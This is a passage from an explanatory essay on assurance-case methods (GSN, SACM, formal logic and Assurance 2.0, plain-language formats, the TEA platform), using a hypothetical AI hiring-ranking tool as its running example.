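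The model covers three kinds of content: arguments, the artefacts that serve as evidence, and terminology. The provider could store G2 as a claim, link it to the test record, and link that record to the tested version of the ranking tool. When the team retrains the tool, software could follow these links and list the claims that need review. SACM also has a profile for UML, so engineers can bring an assurance case into the tools that hold their design models.

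SACM can represent arguments from both GSN and CAE. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2018) lists Adelard and the University of York, where CAE and GSN originated, among the copyright holders of version 2.0. Researchers have since written models that express GSN and CAE in SACM's terms. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, points out that version 2.0 had no visual notation of its own. The current version has one, which adds a third notation to the two that SACM was meant to connect.

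Exchange between tools is less complete than the design suggests. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which defines GSN as an extension of SACM, came out two months after version 3 of GSN but describes version 2, so it lacks the new symbols for objections. It also omits the rules for converting a GSN file into plain SACM. A converter has to relabel each GSN assumption as "assumed", and if its developers omit this step, another company could receive A1 as an ordinary assertion.

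One of the printed rules seems to contain a mistake. Its list of what a SupportedBy link can point to includes goals from other modules, strategies and solutions, but not ordinary goals. A program that enforced the rule literally would reject the link from S1 to G2. Any competent developer would notice and correct this, but each would have to do so separately.

Tools support different parts of GSN. *Standard support* states that gsn2x, which draws diagrams from text files, covers all of core GSN, but that there are no plans to support argument patterns or the symbols for objections. SCSC's *Tools*, a list last updated in May 2025, does not guarantee that any product conforms to the standard. Before two companies agree to exchange "GSN files", they should test whether an argument transfers intact between their tools.

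### Modules for suppliers and busy readers

A complete case can run to hundreds of boxes, and several companies may have written parts of it. GSN lets writers divide it into modules. An "architecture view" shows each module as a single box, with arrows showing which modules support others. A manager interested in fairness can start there and open only the module on that topic.

Modules also help when part of a system comes from a supplier. Suppose the ranking tool relies on another company's software to extract work histories from CVs. The supplier's module might contain the public claim that the software reads employment dates correctly in 98% of CVs. The provider can cite this as an "away goal", a copy of a claim supported in another module. GSN requires the copy to use the supplier's exact wording.

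By citing the claim, the provider also asserts that the supplier's assumptions fit its own use. If the supplier tested only CVs in English and the provider's customers also receive CVs in French, the claim does not support the provider's case, even though the wording matches. The standard lets the two companies use a "contract" module to argue that their settings are compatible, but someone still has to compare the settings.

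The supplier can publish an interface with its public claims and keep the rest of its argument private. SCSC gives protecting intellectual property as a reason to do this. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) 2.3 also lets users select which parts of an argument they disclose to outsiders. This may persuade a supplier to take part when it would otherwise refuse, but an assessor who sees only the interface has to trust whoever checked the private part of the argument.

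### One stored argument, several presentations

Once software holds an argument in a structured form, it can show the same content as a diagram, an indented outline, a short summary or continuous prose. Critics worry that diagrams suit engineers and put off everyone else, but supporters of a shared schema reply that readers can use one of the other formats instead.

Parts of this already exist. In gsn2x's *Syntax in YAML*, each element of an argument is a few lines of plain text giving its wording, the elements that support it and the contexts that apply to it. The writer edits this text and the software draws the diagram. Adelard's software starts with the diagram instead, and Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* advertises that users can add a narrative to the elements of a GSN diagram.

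With GSN's templates, a provider can also draw a repeated argument once, with blanks, and list the details that fill them in a table. If the ranking tool serves ten job categories, the fairness argument for each might differ only in the category, the measured ratio and the test record, so the table would list ten sets of these details. SCSC suggests that tools should ideally let readers switch between this compact form and the complete diagrams. An auditor could then scan the table for the lowest ratio, and an employer that hires only accountants could open the one diagram it needs.

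Machine-readable versions of GSN also let readers search an argument. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turns version 3 into an ontology, a structured description of concepts and relations that software can search. An assessor could use it to find every claim that depends on the selection test, without tracing arrows by hand.

Changing how an argument is presented does not explain its technical terms. If G2 mentions a "selection-rate ratio", an applicant who does not know the term will not understand it any better in an outline than in a diagram. Someone has to write an explanation, which the schema can then store beside the technical claim.

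### Controlled wording

GSN also has rules about wording, because a standard argument structure does little for a badly worded claim. A goal must contain a single statement with a subject and a verb, and a solution must be a noun phrase such as "selection test record". SCSC warns against the "essay in the box", where a writer packs several claims into one element and readers cannot tell from the diagram which of them has support.

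The club also lists words that mean almost nothing unless the writer defines them, including "effective", "normal" and "appropriate". A provider that copied the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy into a goal would have to add a context defining that level in terms someone can verify.

Ambiguous grammar is also a problem. SCSC finds at least five readings of the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", so two reviewers could approve it while interpreting it differently.

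A more ambitious approach is to build claims from an agreed dictionary. In *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions in the Assurance of CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computers that control physical equipment), Attwood, Conmy and Kelly noted that less than a tenth of the first GSN standard dealt with language. They used an OMG standard for business vocabularies to define the terms in several safety standards and record how the terms relate.

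This helped them find false matches. Suppose a company has developed software to "SIL 4" under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and wants to sell it for aircraft, where the corresponding claim would be "DAL A". Both labels grade how critical something is, but IEC 61508 applies its level to a safety function, while the aviation guideline applies its level to a system or component. The company would have to explain this difference and might need more evidence.

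The ranking tool could have a similar problem with "accuracy". The supplier of the CV-reading software might use the word for the share of dates its software extracts correctly, while the provider uses it for the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. A shared dictionary would list these as two separate terms. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) has room for such a dictionary and lets writers group terms by the standard, project or system they belong to.

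Attwood and colleagues also proposed templates for common types of claim, including claims about hazards, faults and the adequacy of an analysis. They tried the templates on an invented anti-lock braking system. Their dictionary recorded that a safety measure mitigates a fault, and they used this to build the claim that range detection "adequately" mitigates a calculation bug. They had to add "adequately" themselves because the dictionary described how faults and measures relate, but not how much mitigation is enough.

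A template for the ranking tool could require the provider to name the measure, the group, the type of job and the minimum, which would make claims from different providers easier to compare. But the researchers said their method and its software were at an early stage, and a braking system they invented themselves is an easy test of it.

### Converting prose with language models

Most companies already have documents in prose, and turning them into diagrams takes time. SCSC describes a manual method in which the writer highlights the claims, evidence and assumptions in different colours, works out how they connect, and draws the diagram. Language models can take over much of this work. In an early trial in 2023, Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to generate safety cases in GSN for an X-ray system and for a component that recognises tyre noise. The results were moderately accurate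 and close in meaning to cases written by people. Models have improved greatly since then.

Even a better model would have to interpret unclear sentences. For example, the provider said the test applicants were "typical of those our customers receive". A model could record this as a goal, which needs evidence; as an assumption, which the provider admits to making without support; or as context, which readers may not treat as something to check. All three diagrams would follow the rules of GSN, so a syntax checker could not show which one is correct. The person who wrote the sentence has to say what they meant.

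A model may also repair an argument while converting it. If the prose jumps from the test result to a conclusion about next year's applicants, the model might add the missing goal that those applicants are similar to the ones tested. This is useful to an author revising a draft, but it can mislead a reviewer because the diagram makes the provider's reasoning look more complete than it was. The software should therefore mark anything it adds.

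Converting GSN to prose is easier because the structure already exists, but fluent writing can hide a gap. For example, "Tests indicate that the tool treats women and men alike" reads well but leaves out G5. If each sentence were linked to the element it came from, a simple program could list any assumption or undeveloped goal that no sentence mentions. A person would still have to compare the sentence about G5 with the goal itself, because the program could not check whether the sentence stated the gap clearly.

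### When the versions disagree

Presenting one argument in several ways helps only if the versions agree. Suppose the provider retrains the tool and the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.78. A diagram drawn from the stored argument will show the new figure the next time someone opens it. But a leaflet written by hand the year before, which may be the only part of the case that applicants read, will still show 0.86.

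Even careful specialists can describe a notation inconsistently. Version 3 of GSN introduced the "assurance claim point", a small black square that refers readers to a separate argument about how much confidence a link or document deserves. In the standard, SCSC allows the square on elements that refer to a document or other artefact, such as solutions and contexts. In slides summarising the changes, dated the same month, SCSC also allows it on assumptions and justifications. An engineer who learned GSN from the slides could draw a diagram that the standard does not permit.

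The risk is small when software regenerates a presentation from the stored argument, and larger when people write and maintain the text separately. A provider can reduce it by keeping hand-written text in the same file as the element it explains, so that anyone who changes G2 is reminded to revise its explanation. The provider should also state which version counts if two disagree. Otherwise a regulator might approve the diagram while an employer relies on a summary that claims more.

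A summary can mislead even if it contains no errors. If a collapsed view shows only G1 and the names of three modules, the reader cannot see that G5 has no support. GSN's default module interface guards against this by listing the goals that still need support and the assumptions behind each public claim. Writers can also publish a narrower interface, which should keep the assumptions behind any goal it shows. But the standard does not explicitly require the narrower interface to list every unsupported goal, so a cautious employer would ask for the default.

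### The trouble with context

Readers of a shared notation will understand an argument the same way only if they agree on what the symbols mean. The most telling criticism of GSN from within the field is that, for many years, the definition of context, one of its six elements, could be read in several ways.

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, took an example from the GSN standard. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe, and a context attached to it reads "Control System Definition". This could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition document, in which case someone has to check it. It could identify which system the argument is about, in which case it is neither true nor false. Or it could point readers to more details, but then its effect on the argument is unclear, because they might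 look up anything.

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues published a method that treated context in yet another way. Under this method, a writer who cited a list of hazards as context was asserting that it was the right list and that it was complete and correct. But the standard told writers not to use context for information that supports a claim. Graydon concluded that the two uses contradicted each other.

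This matters most when reviewers divide a large case between them. Suppose the provider attaches the context "last year's applicants, from employers' records" to strategy S1. The reviewer of the upper part thinks it only describes whom the argument covers and sees nothing to check. The reviewer of the lower part assumes that a colleague has confirmed that the records are complete. Both follow a reasonable reading of GSN, but neither discovers that the employers deleted the records of people who withdrew, many of them women.

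Graydon proposed that a context should only explain a term. Its text would have the form "term: meaning", and readers would substitute the meaning wherever the term appeared in the argument. A writer could not give one term two meanings in the same part of the argument or define it circularly. Anything that might be false would have to go elsewhere. In a revised case for an insulin pump, he moved the claim that the hazard list was complete from the context to a goal, which needs evidence. Some diagrams would become wordier, but he thought the added clarity justified this.

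The standard has not adopted this rule. Version 2 of SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018) still defines a context as either a reference or a statement, and version 3 repeats the definition. Both also say that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a statement only clarifies.

Version 3 did add the assurance claim point, drawn as a black square. A writer can place one on a context to point to a separate argument that the document is trustworthy, or on the link to the context to point to an argument that the document belongs there. The provider could use one to argue that the employers' records are complete. This helps a writer who realises that the context needs support, but the square is optional, so a context without one is as ambiguous as before.

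The data model distinguishes some of the readings of a context. SCSC stores a context as a claim if it is a statement, such as the name of the project's contractors, and as a reference if it points to a document, such as a system design. Software can therefore distinguish claims from references, but it cannot determine whether the writer vouches for the contents of a referenced document.

CAE avoids this problem because it has no context element, though Graydon notes that an informal argument in any notation can be vague for other reasons. A provider that prefers GSN can still follow his rule, because version 3 permits contexts that only define terms. The outline of the ranking tool's case already follows the rule, since C1 defines "disadvantage" and the claim that test applicants resemble real ones is a goal that the provider has to support.

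## The case for machine-checked logic

A program that draws GSN diagrams can reject a misplaced arrow, but it cannot check whether the goals beneath a claim are enough to establish it. If the provider of the ranking tool deleted G3, the goal that test applicants resemble real ones, the diagram would still follow every rule of the notation. Some computer scientists would therefore write the argument in symbolic logic, so that a program can check whether each conclusion follows from the statements that support it. People would still have to judge whether those statements are true.

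The best-known advocate of this approach is John Rushby of SRI International. His paper *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) suggests imagining a small change that breaks the argument in a sound safety case for a real system, then asking how confident anyone can be that a reviewer would notice. Safety cases can run to thousands of pages, and researchers had already found faulty reasoning in several. Rushby had also seen theorem provers (programs that check or find logical proofs) expose flaws in arguments he had made and considered obvious.

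He proposed giving the logical part of the review to a prover and saving the experts' time for questions that need judgement, such as whether the engineers found every hazard. Safety arguments suit a prover because they are "large, but simple", with many easy steps and few ingenious ones. He saw little point in formalising them unless the checking was fully automatic.

### The ranking tool's argument in logic

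The writer first turns each claim into a predicate, a named statement about whatever appears in its brackets. For example, `similar(a, b)` might mean that applicant groups `a` and `b` resemble each other. The writer then lists axioms, which the prover treats as true. Some axioms state what a document would establish if reviewers accepted it, and others state which claims together establish a further claim. When reviewers accept a document, they record this as another axiom.

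With ⇒ for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the provider's case might look like this:

1. `accepted(test_record) ⇒ ratio_in_test ≥ 0.80`
2. `accepted(comparison) ⇒ similar(test_applicants, future_applicants)`
3. `ratio_in_test ≥ 0.80 ∧ similar(test_applicants, future_applicants) ⇒ no_disadvantage(tool)`
4. `accepted(test_record)`
5. `accepted(comparison)`

The prover combines lines 1 and 4 to derive the ratio, and lines 2 and 5 to derive the similarity. Line 3 then gives the conclusion, `no_disadvantage(tool)`.

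If a reviewer deletes line 5 because the comparison covers only three employers, the prover can no longer reach the conclusion. Suppose the provider then limits line 2 to applicants at those three employers. The proof still fails, because line 3 requires a statement about all future applicants, so the provider has to narrow the conclusion as well.

The prover has no definition of "similar". The proof would still succeed if the provider replaced the word with "purple" throughout, or lowered both minimums to 0.40. Rushby left such terms undefined on purpose. In his example of a control system with three hazards, an axiom states that if reviewers accept the hazard analysis, those three are all the hazards. The prover uses the list but does not check whether it is complete.

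PVS, the SRI prover that Rushby used, can also list the axioms a proof relied on. Reviewers can treat this list as everything they have to judge. If the provider had added an impressive accuracy study that the proof didn't use, it would not appear on the list.

### Switching objections on and off

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) distinguished doubt about the reasoning ("logic doubt") from doubt about how complete and accurate people's knowledge of the system is ("epistemic doubt"). A prover can largely remove logic doubt. To help reviewers explore epistemic doubt, he gave premises defeaters that can be switched on or off, so a premise *p* becomes "if there is no defeater for *p*, then *p*". A reviewer who doubts the premise turns its defeater on and runs the proof again.

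When he formalised the written case for the control system, he immediately found that its last paragraph, on the quality of the software development, had no clear connection to the rest. He then imagined a dispute about whether two of the hazards could occur together. In it, the developers claim that handling each hazard separately also deals with the combination. When the reviewers switch on a defeater for this premise, the proof of safety fails.

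The developers next offer evidence from an earlier, similar system, and the proof succeeds. The reviewers doubt the similarity, so they switch on a second defeater and the proof fails again. Finally, both sides agree that each line of argument has flaws but that the two would not both be wrong. They add this as an axiom, and the proof succeeds.

The exercise shows exactly which assumptions the reviewers had to accept before they could approve the system. But the last axiom was the most doubtful statement in the case, and the prover accepted it without evidence. If the ranking tool's provider had run two selection tests using the same unrealistic job applications, both tests could easily be wrong.

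### Assurance 2.0

Rushby later developed a less symbolic version of the idea with Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, keep claims in ordinary language but want every step to be deductive where possible, so that the lower claims guarantee the one above. They call the result "natural language deductivism". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe five kinds of step, which they call blocks:

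- **Concretion** makes a claim more precise. "The tool does not disadvantage women" becomes "the selection-rate ratio is at least 0.80".
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as real applicants with test applicants.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one for each job category.
- **Calculation** derives a value from other values, such as the ratio from the two selection rates.
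- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to the evidence for it.

A step can also have a "side-claim", which states what must be true for the lower claims to guarantee the higher one. For example, when a writer divides a claim into parts, the side-claim has to establish that the list of parts is complete and that whatever holds for each part also holds for the whole.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the provider tests the tool in two job categories, finds a ratio of 0.90 in each, and concludes that the overall ratio must be above 0.80. The figures could be as follows:

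| Category | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 450 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Marketing | 10 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 0.90 |
| Both | 460 of 1,000 | 126 of 1,000 | 0.27 |

The overall ratio is only 0.27 because most women applied for marketing jobs, where the tool shortlisted few people of either sex. A writer who had to defend the side-claim might well discover this. The provider could then claim only that the ratio is high enough within each category, and explain why that is the right comparison.

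Clarissa/asce, the software for Assurance 2.0, checks that the steps connect and lead to a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence, a marked assumption or a doubt the developers have knowingly accepted. It does not interpret the claims, so people decide whether each step is deductive. Assurance 2.0 therefore leaves more of the logic to human reviewers than Rushby's original proposal did. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which language models translate claims into a form that other software can analyse, and they plan to develop this further.

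They also want communities of specialists to write and review reusable arguments, which they call "theories", and hope that these will supplement or replace parts of future standards. A theory of selection tests could state when a test is a good guide to real hiring. Each provider would then need to show that its own test met those conditions, instead of inventing the whole argument.

### Weighing the evidence

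Someone has to decide whether evidence is good enough before it can support a deduction. Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured" from "something useful". The measurement in the test record is how many women and men the tool shortlisted. The useful claim is about how the tool treats applicants in general, and the writer has to justify inferring that claim from the measurement.

Good evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares the two probabilities:

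(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the tool shortlists 25% of men and is tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It would pass, by scoring at least 0.80, about 93% of the time if its true ratio were 0.90, and still about 23% of the time if its true ratio were 0.75. The measure is therefore about 0.6, so passing the test is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

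The same test provides no evidence for some claims. If none of the test applications included a career break, a tool that penalised career breaks would pass as often as one that did not, so the measure would be 0 for the claim that the tool treats career breaks fairly. Bloomfield and Rushby think informally asking how a bad system would have performed is often enough to reveal weak evidence, and they do not usually recommend calculating exact figures.

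### Indefeasibility and defeaters

A case meets the "indefeasibility criterion" when its developers have searched for doubts and dealt with them so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may leave some doubts unresolved if they have examined them and can justify accepting them. Developers can also use the criterion to decide when to stop adding evidence, although it relies on their judgement that they have searched hard enough.

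Suppose a reviewer of the ranking tool writes "the test included too few career breaks" and attaches this to the claim that test applicants resemble real ones. That claim immediately counts as unsupported, along with every claim above it. The developers then investigate, with three possible results:

- **The objection is correct.** The provider has to revise the argument, and perhaps the tool.
- **The objection is wrong.** The provider records why, and the claim regains its support. Later reviewers with the same worry can read the answer.
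- **The objection is correct but minor.** The provider can accept it as a "residual doubt" if the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequence, is low enough.

A successful objection usually removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the test included too few career breaks, it would be a poor guide, but that would not prove that the tool treats women unfairly.

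The developers also have to consider minor doubts together. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic code analysis, where people may have to review warnings that the software cannot resolve. Ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not, because each review could contain a mistake.

To counter confirmation bias, Assurance 2.0 also lets a team start with the opposite claim, such as "the tool disadvantages women", and try to refute it. Alternatively, a separate team can write a "countercase" against the system. But a team that wants to finish its case could still record only the objections it can answer, so the method works best when outsiders raise some of the objections.

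### Numbers for confidence

Two cases can both be logically sound even if one has much better evidence. To compare them, Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed estimating confidence in each premise and combining the estimates. If the provider were 90% confident in each of three independent premises, multiplying the figures would give 73% confidence in the conclusion. Adding the three 10% doubts would give 30% doubt, or 70% confidence, which is more cautious and does not depend on the premises being independent.

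If the provider deletes one of the premises, the product rises from 73% to 81%, even though the argument has become worse. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that, unless the deleted premise was redundant, the remaining ones would no longer guarantee the conclusion, and the provider would have to repair the logic before calculating anything. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because they had developed more precise methods that account for how the premises support the conclusion.

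They had already warned that the figures mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparisons. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The researchers found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though trying to do so helped them improve the case. A regulator should therefore be wary of a provider that reports "73% confidence" as though it were a measurement.

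### Opaque AI systems

Assurance 2.0 is difficult to apply to AI because a strong case requires near-complete understanding of how the critical parts of a system work. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider such understanding infeasible for systems built by machine learning. They prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can assure by conventional methods. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that the field has been moving in the wrong direction, from the safe use of AI towards "safe AI".

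The ranking tool could have a guard that counts the women and men on each shortlist and alerts the provider when the ratio falls below 0.80. Engineers could verify this short program completely. But it would need many applicants to distinguish bias from chance, and some women would already have lost an interview by the time it raised an alarm. It also could not detect whether the tool had rejected the best-qualified women, because a person or another AI system would have to judge their applications. A guard for a self-driving car has a similar problem, since it may need AI to recognise other vehicles.

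The 2024 paper also discusses tools that assess job applications. One common check is to change an applicant's recorded race or gender and run the decision again. Bloomfield and Rushby regard an unchanged result as weak evidence of fairness, because other details can act as proxies for race or gender. A tool that ignores the gender field could still mark women down for career breaks or for attending a women's college.

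Writing the argument as an Assurance 2.0 step makes its weakness easy to find. The check measures whether the ranking changes with the gender field, while the useful claim is that the tool does not disadvantage women. To infer the second from the first, the provider would need a side-claim that nothing else in an application is related to gender, which is almost certainly false.

### Proofs and ordinary documents in Isabelle/SACM

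Researchers at the University of York and their colleagues instead built the structure of SACM into Isabelle, a theorem prover, so that one document can contain both machine-checked proofs and ordinary evidence. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) uses an early version for part of a security case for Tokeneer, a demonstration system that controls entry to a secure area. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) presents a fuller version. For that version, the researchers proved that a formal model of a system met its security requirements and combined the proofs with other material in a modular case.

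In Isabelle/SACM, a writer can state a claim in English and insert references to definitions, theorems and documents. Isabelle checks that each reference points to an existing item of the right type. It also checks that the argument has a permitted structure and that readers can trace claims to their evidence.

The provider of the ranking tool could prove that its sorting program never places a lower-scoring applicant above a higher-scoring one, and cite this theorem beside the selection test record. If a programmer later changed the formal model of the program so that the proof failed, Isabelle would report an error. It would not detect that the employers had begun to attract different applicants, because the model does not include that information. Someone would also have to confirm that the model matched the actual program.

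### What the supporters concede

None of these researchers expects to formalise a whole case. Rushby says people will probably need to review probabilities, expert judgement and sets that nobody knows completely, such as the set of all hazards. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* states that assurance cases "can never be fully formalised", because people have to validate the models informally. *ACCESS* (2024), which covers later work with Isabelle/SACM, also states that proving properties of a formal model is never enough to assure a system.

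Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a feature called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from a single faulty sensor. As far as Rushby could tell, writing in SRI International's *assurance cases*, the software met its requirements, and the fatal mistakes were in the design of the feature. A proof that the software met those requirements would have been correct but would not have prevented the crashes.

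The supporters also accept that they have not shown how much formal checking helps. In 2010 Rushby admitted that he did not know whether bad logic was a threat in real safety cases, as opposed to teaching examples, and called experiments on the benefits of formalisation the most important task ahead. He said the short example in his 2013 demonstration was too small to show the method's main attraction, which is that it can handle large and complicated cases.

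People also have to understand a case, and a completed proof does not ensure this by itself. Rushby added the switches so that people could explore and challenge a case. He wants to check the logic of arguments that people have developed in GSN or other readable formats, not to replace those formats.

### Whether deduction only moves the doubt

Critics object that making an argument deductive only moves the doubt into its premises. If the provider is 90% sure that next year's applicants will resemble those in the test, stating this as a premise does not make the provider any surer of the conclusion.

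Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their premises are only "reasonable or plausible" and that the conclusion is therefore no more certain than those premises. They argue, however, that a step whose lower claims merely suggest the higher one is either fallacious or missing a claim. Once the writer adds the missing claim, a reviewer can ask for evidence for it or attach a defeater to it. They say deductive steps ensure that "doubts have nowhere to hide". If developers do not yet know what is missing, they can add a side-claim that reads "something missing here", which stays visibly unsupported until they replace it.

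This is a good reply when the added premise is specific. A reviewer who reads "Career breaks are as common among test applicants as among real ones" knows what to check. "The test is a reliable guide to real use" makes the argument just as deductive but gives the reviewer almost no information. A careful writer could list the same doubts beside an inductive argument, so the main benefit of requiring deduction is that careless writers have to look for them too. They may still do it badly, and a prover can't distinguish a useful premise from an empty one.

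Rushby thinks less strictly logical styles of argument suit morality and aesthetics, where reasonable people can hold different views. He expects a safety case, by contrast, to rest on agreed evidence about a designed object, so reasonable people must accept the conclusion if the argument is sound.

The ranking tool's case does not fall clearly on either side of this division. An applicant could accept every figure in the test record and still reject line 3 because she thinks the minimum of 0.80 is too low. The formal version shows both parties which line they disagree about, but they would have to settle the disagreement by other means.

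## The case for plain language and public participation

An applicant who thinks a minimum ratio of 0.80 is too low has to follow the provider's argument before she can dispute it, and even then the provider can ignore her. Some researchers want to write assurance cases as text instead of diagrams so that they are easier to read. Others want the people a system affects to help decide what its claims mean, especially claims that it is fair or explainable. A provider could adopt either proposal without the other, for example by publishing a clear essay that no applicant had helped to write.

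### Text instead of diagrams

GSN's supporters expect a diagram to make an argument easier to follow. NASA's Michael Holloway questioned this in *Safety Case Notations* (2008). Holloway agreed that diagrams probably help people who prefer pictures, but expected people who prefer words to find GSN confusing or unappealing, and reported having that reaction. Lawyers and philosophers, whose work depends on argument, write almost entirely in prose.

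Holloway took a GSN argument that a control system is acceptably safe and rewrote it in five text notations:

| Notation | How it presents the argument |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | Ordinary paragraphs, in which words like "because" link claims to reasons |
| Structured prose | Paragraphs that name each claim, context, justification and piece of evidence as such |
| Argument outline | Short numbered statements, indented below the claims they support |
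| Mathematical proof | Two columns, as in school geometry, with each statement beside its reason |
| LISP style | Nested brackets, modelled on the programming language LISP, with a short name for each element |

In the proof format, the writer has to spell out steps that they could skip in prose. To show that a hazard is under control, the writer puts its estimated probability on one line, the highest permitted probability on another, and the conclusion on a third. Holloway heads each proof "establish" instead of "prove", because safety arguments are rarely deductive.

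Text is not always plain language. In the LISP version, for example, the claim about one hazard is written as `(claim H2OK (justification CatHaz) (evidence FTA))`. A programmer might like this notation, but a job applicant would probably prefer the diagram.

A common criticism of prose is that it makes the structure of an argument hard to see. Holloway replied that this can happen but does not have to, and that the clearest safety case in an earlier study was in prose. That example shows only that a good writer can make the structure clear. Holloway's own prose version has an error that is easy to miss. It concludes that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the outline correctly has "eliminated". Someone drawing a diagram could make the same mistake, but a reviewer is probably more likely to notice it in a short statement on its own line.

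Holloway expected engineers to end up writing safety cases mainly in text, supported by diagrams, but had not tested any of the five notations.

### The ranking tool's claim as a monograph

*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) developed two text formats in more detail. The "monograph" reads like a short paper. It states the main conclusion, lists the premises, argues for each premise from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. The "tabular" format is the same except that the argument goes into a table with columns for a label, a conclusion and its support. Both formats come with model sentences for writers to complete or adapt.

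The fairness argument for the ranking tool could look like this as a monograph:

- Conclusion: We argue that the tool does not *disadvantage* women who apply for office jobs, because it shortlisted enough women in a test and the test applicants resemble those it will rank. We assume that employers interview the applicants whom the tool shortlists.
- Premises:
  - The selection-rate ratio in the test was at least 0.80 (R1).
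  - The test applicants resemble the applicants whom the tool will rank (R4).
    - They match last year's applicants at three employers (R2).
    - Applicants at other employers are similar to those at the three (R3).
- Argument:
  - R1: By examining the selection test record, which gives 0.86, we conclude that the ratio was at least 0.80.
  - R2: By examining the three employers' records, we conclude that the test applicants match last year's in occupation, age and career breaks, within five percentage points.
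  - R3: Based on evidence to be provided at a later date, we conclude that applicants at other employers are similar.
  - R4: Based on R2 and R3, we conclude that the test applicants resemble those whom the tool will rank.
  - R5: Based on R1 and R4, we conclude that the tool does not disadvantage women who apply for office jobs.
- Glossary: *Disadvantage* means a selection-rate ratio below 0.80.

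R3 copies the wording that Heavner and Holloway use for an unfinished argument in an example where a teenager tries to convince his father that a friend is a safe enough driver. The wording is risky because it states a conclusion before anyone has the evidence. A hurried reader could miss that gap more easily than the hollow diamond that GSN puts under an undeveloped goal. "We have not yet shown that applicants at other employers are similar" would be clearer.

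Heavner and Holloway based the formats partly on psychological research about reading. People who know little about a subject tend to learn more from a text that spells out every step, so the monograph suits newcomers. People who already know the subject can learn more when they have to fill some gaps themselves, so the table suits them better. Writers should state each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is.

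This research was about learning from texts, but a reader can learn a great deal from an assurance case without noticing that it is wrong. Heavner and Holloway say they do not know which format is easier to understand or more likely to bias an assessor. They sketched an experiment to find out, with 24 arguments about two safe and two unsafe systems. Each system would have one compelling and one unconvincing argument, each presented as a diagram, a monograph and a table. They were most concerned about compelling arguments for unsafe systems.

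The monograph still contains the term "selection-rate ratio". For applicants, the provider could write: "If equal numbers of women and men applied, the tool would shortlist about 86 women for every 100 men. We would accept 80." Applicants could then ask why 80 is acceptable without knowing statistics, but clear wording does not give them any say in the answer.

### Deciding what counts as fair

Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* that a system often cannot satisfy several statistical measures of fairness at once. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and 300 of the women and 200 of the men are qualified. A tool that shortlisted exactly the qualified applicants would give every qualified person the same chance, but it would shortlist women at one and a half times the men's rate. Shortlisting 250 women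 and 250 men would equalize the rates, but it would leave out at least 50 qualified women and include at least 50 unqualified men.

Engineers can calculate both results, but they can't tell from the calculations which tool is fairer. Drawing on moral and political philosophy, Burr and colleagues argue that developers should defend such choices with reasons that other people could accept. If developers cannot find such reasons, the choice itself may be indefensible.

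The people affected may also know how to interpret the evidence. In workshops on mental health apps, users warned that someone who stops opening an app may be deeply depressed, or may be doing well and busy with other things. A developer who always treated falling use as a sign of recovery, or always as a sign of failure, would misread some of the data. Likewise, job applicants might know that women often describe career breaks as freelance work, so a test that counted only declared breaks would miss many career breaks.

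### The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of York have built the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, a free tool for writing assurance cases about ethical goals. They explain in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* that they wanted to extend an established safety method to goals such as fairness, and to let a wider range of people help create ethical standards.

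A TEA case has three basic elements. The goal claim is what the team wants to show, such as "the tool is fair to applicants". In the property claims, the team explains what the goal means for the particular system and what they did to achieve it. Evidence supports the property claims. The writer can also describe the context in which people will use the system.

The team should begin the case while planning the system. It chooses a goal, then goes through 12 stages of a typical project, from planning and data collection to monitoring and retirement, and asks which decisions at each stage could affect that goal. It consults the people affected, carries out the work, and gathers the resulting records as evidence.

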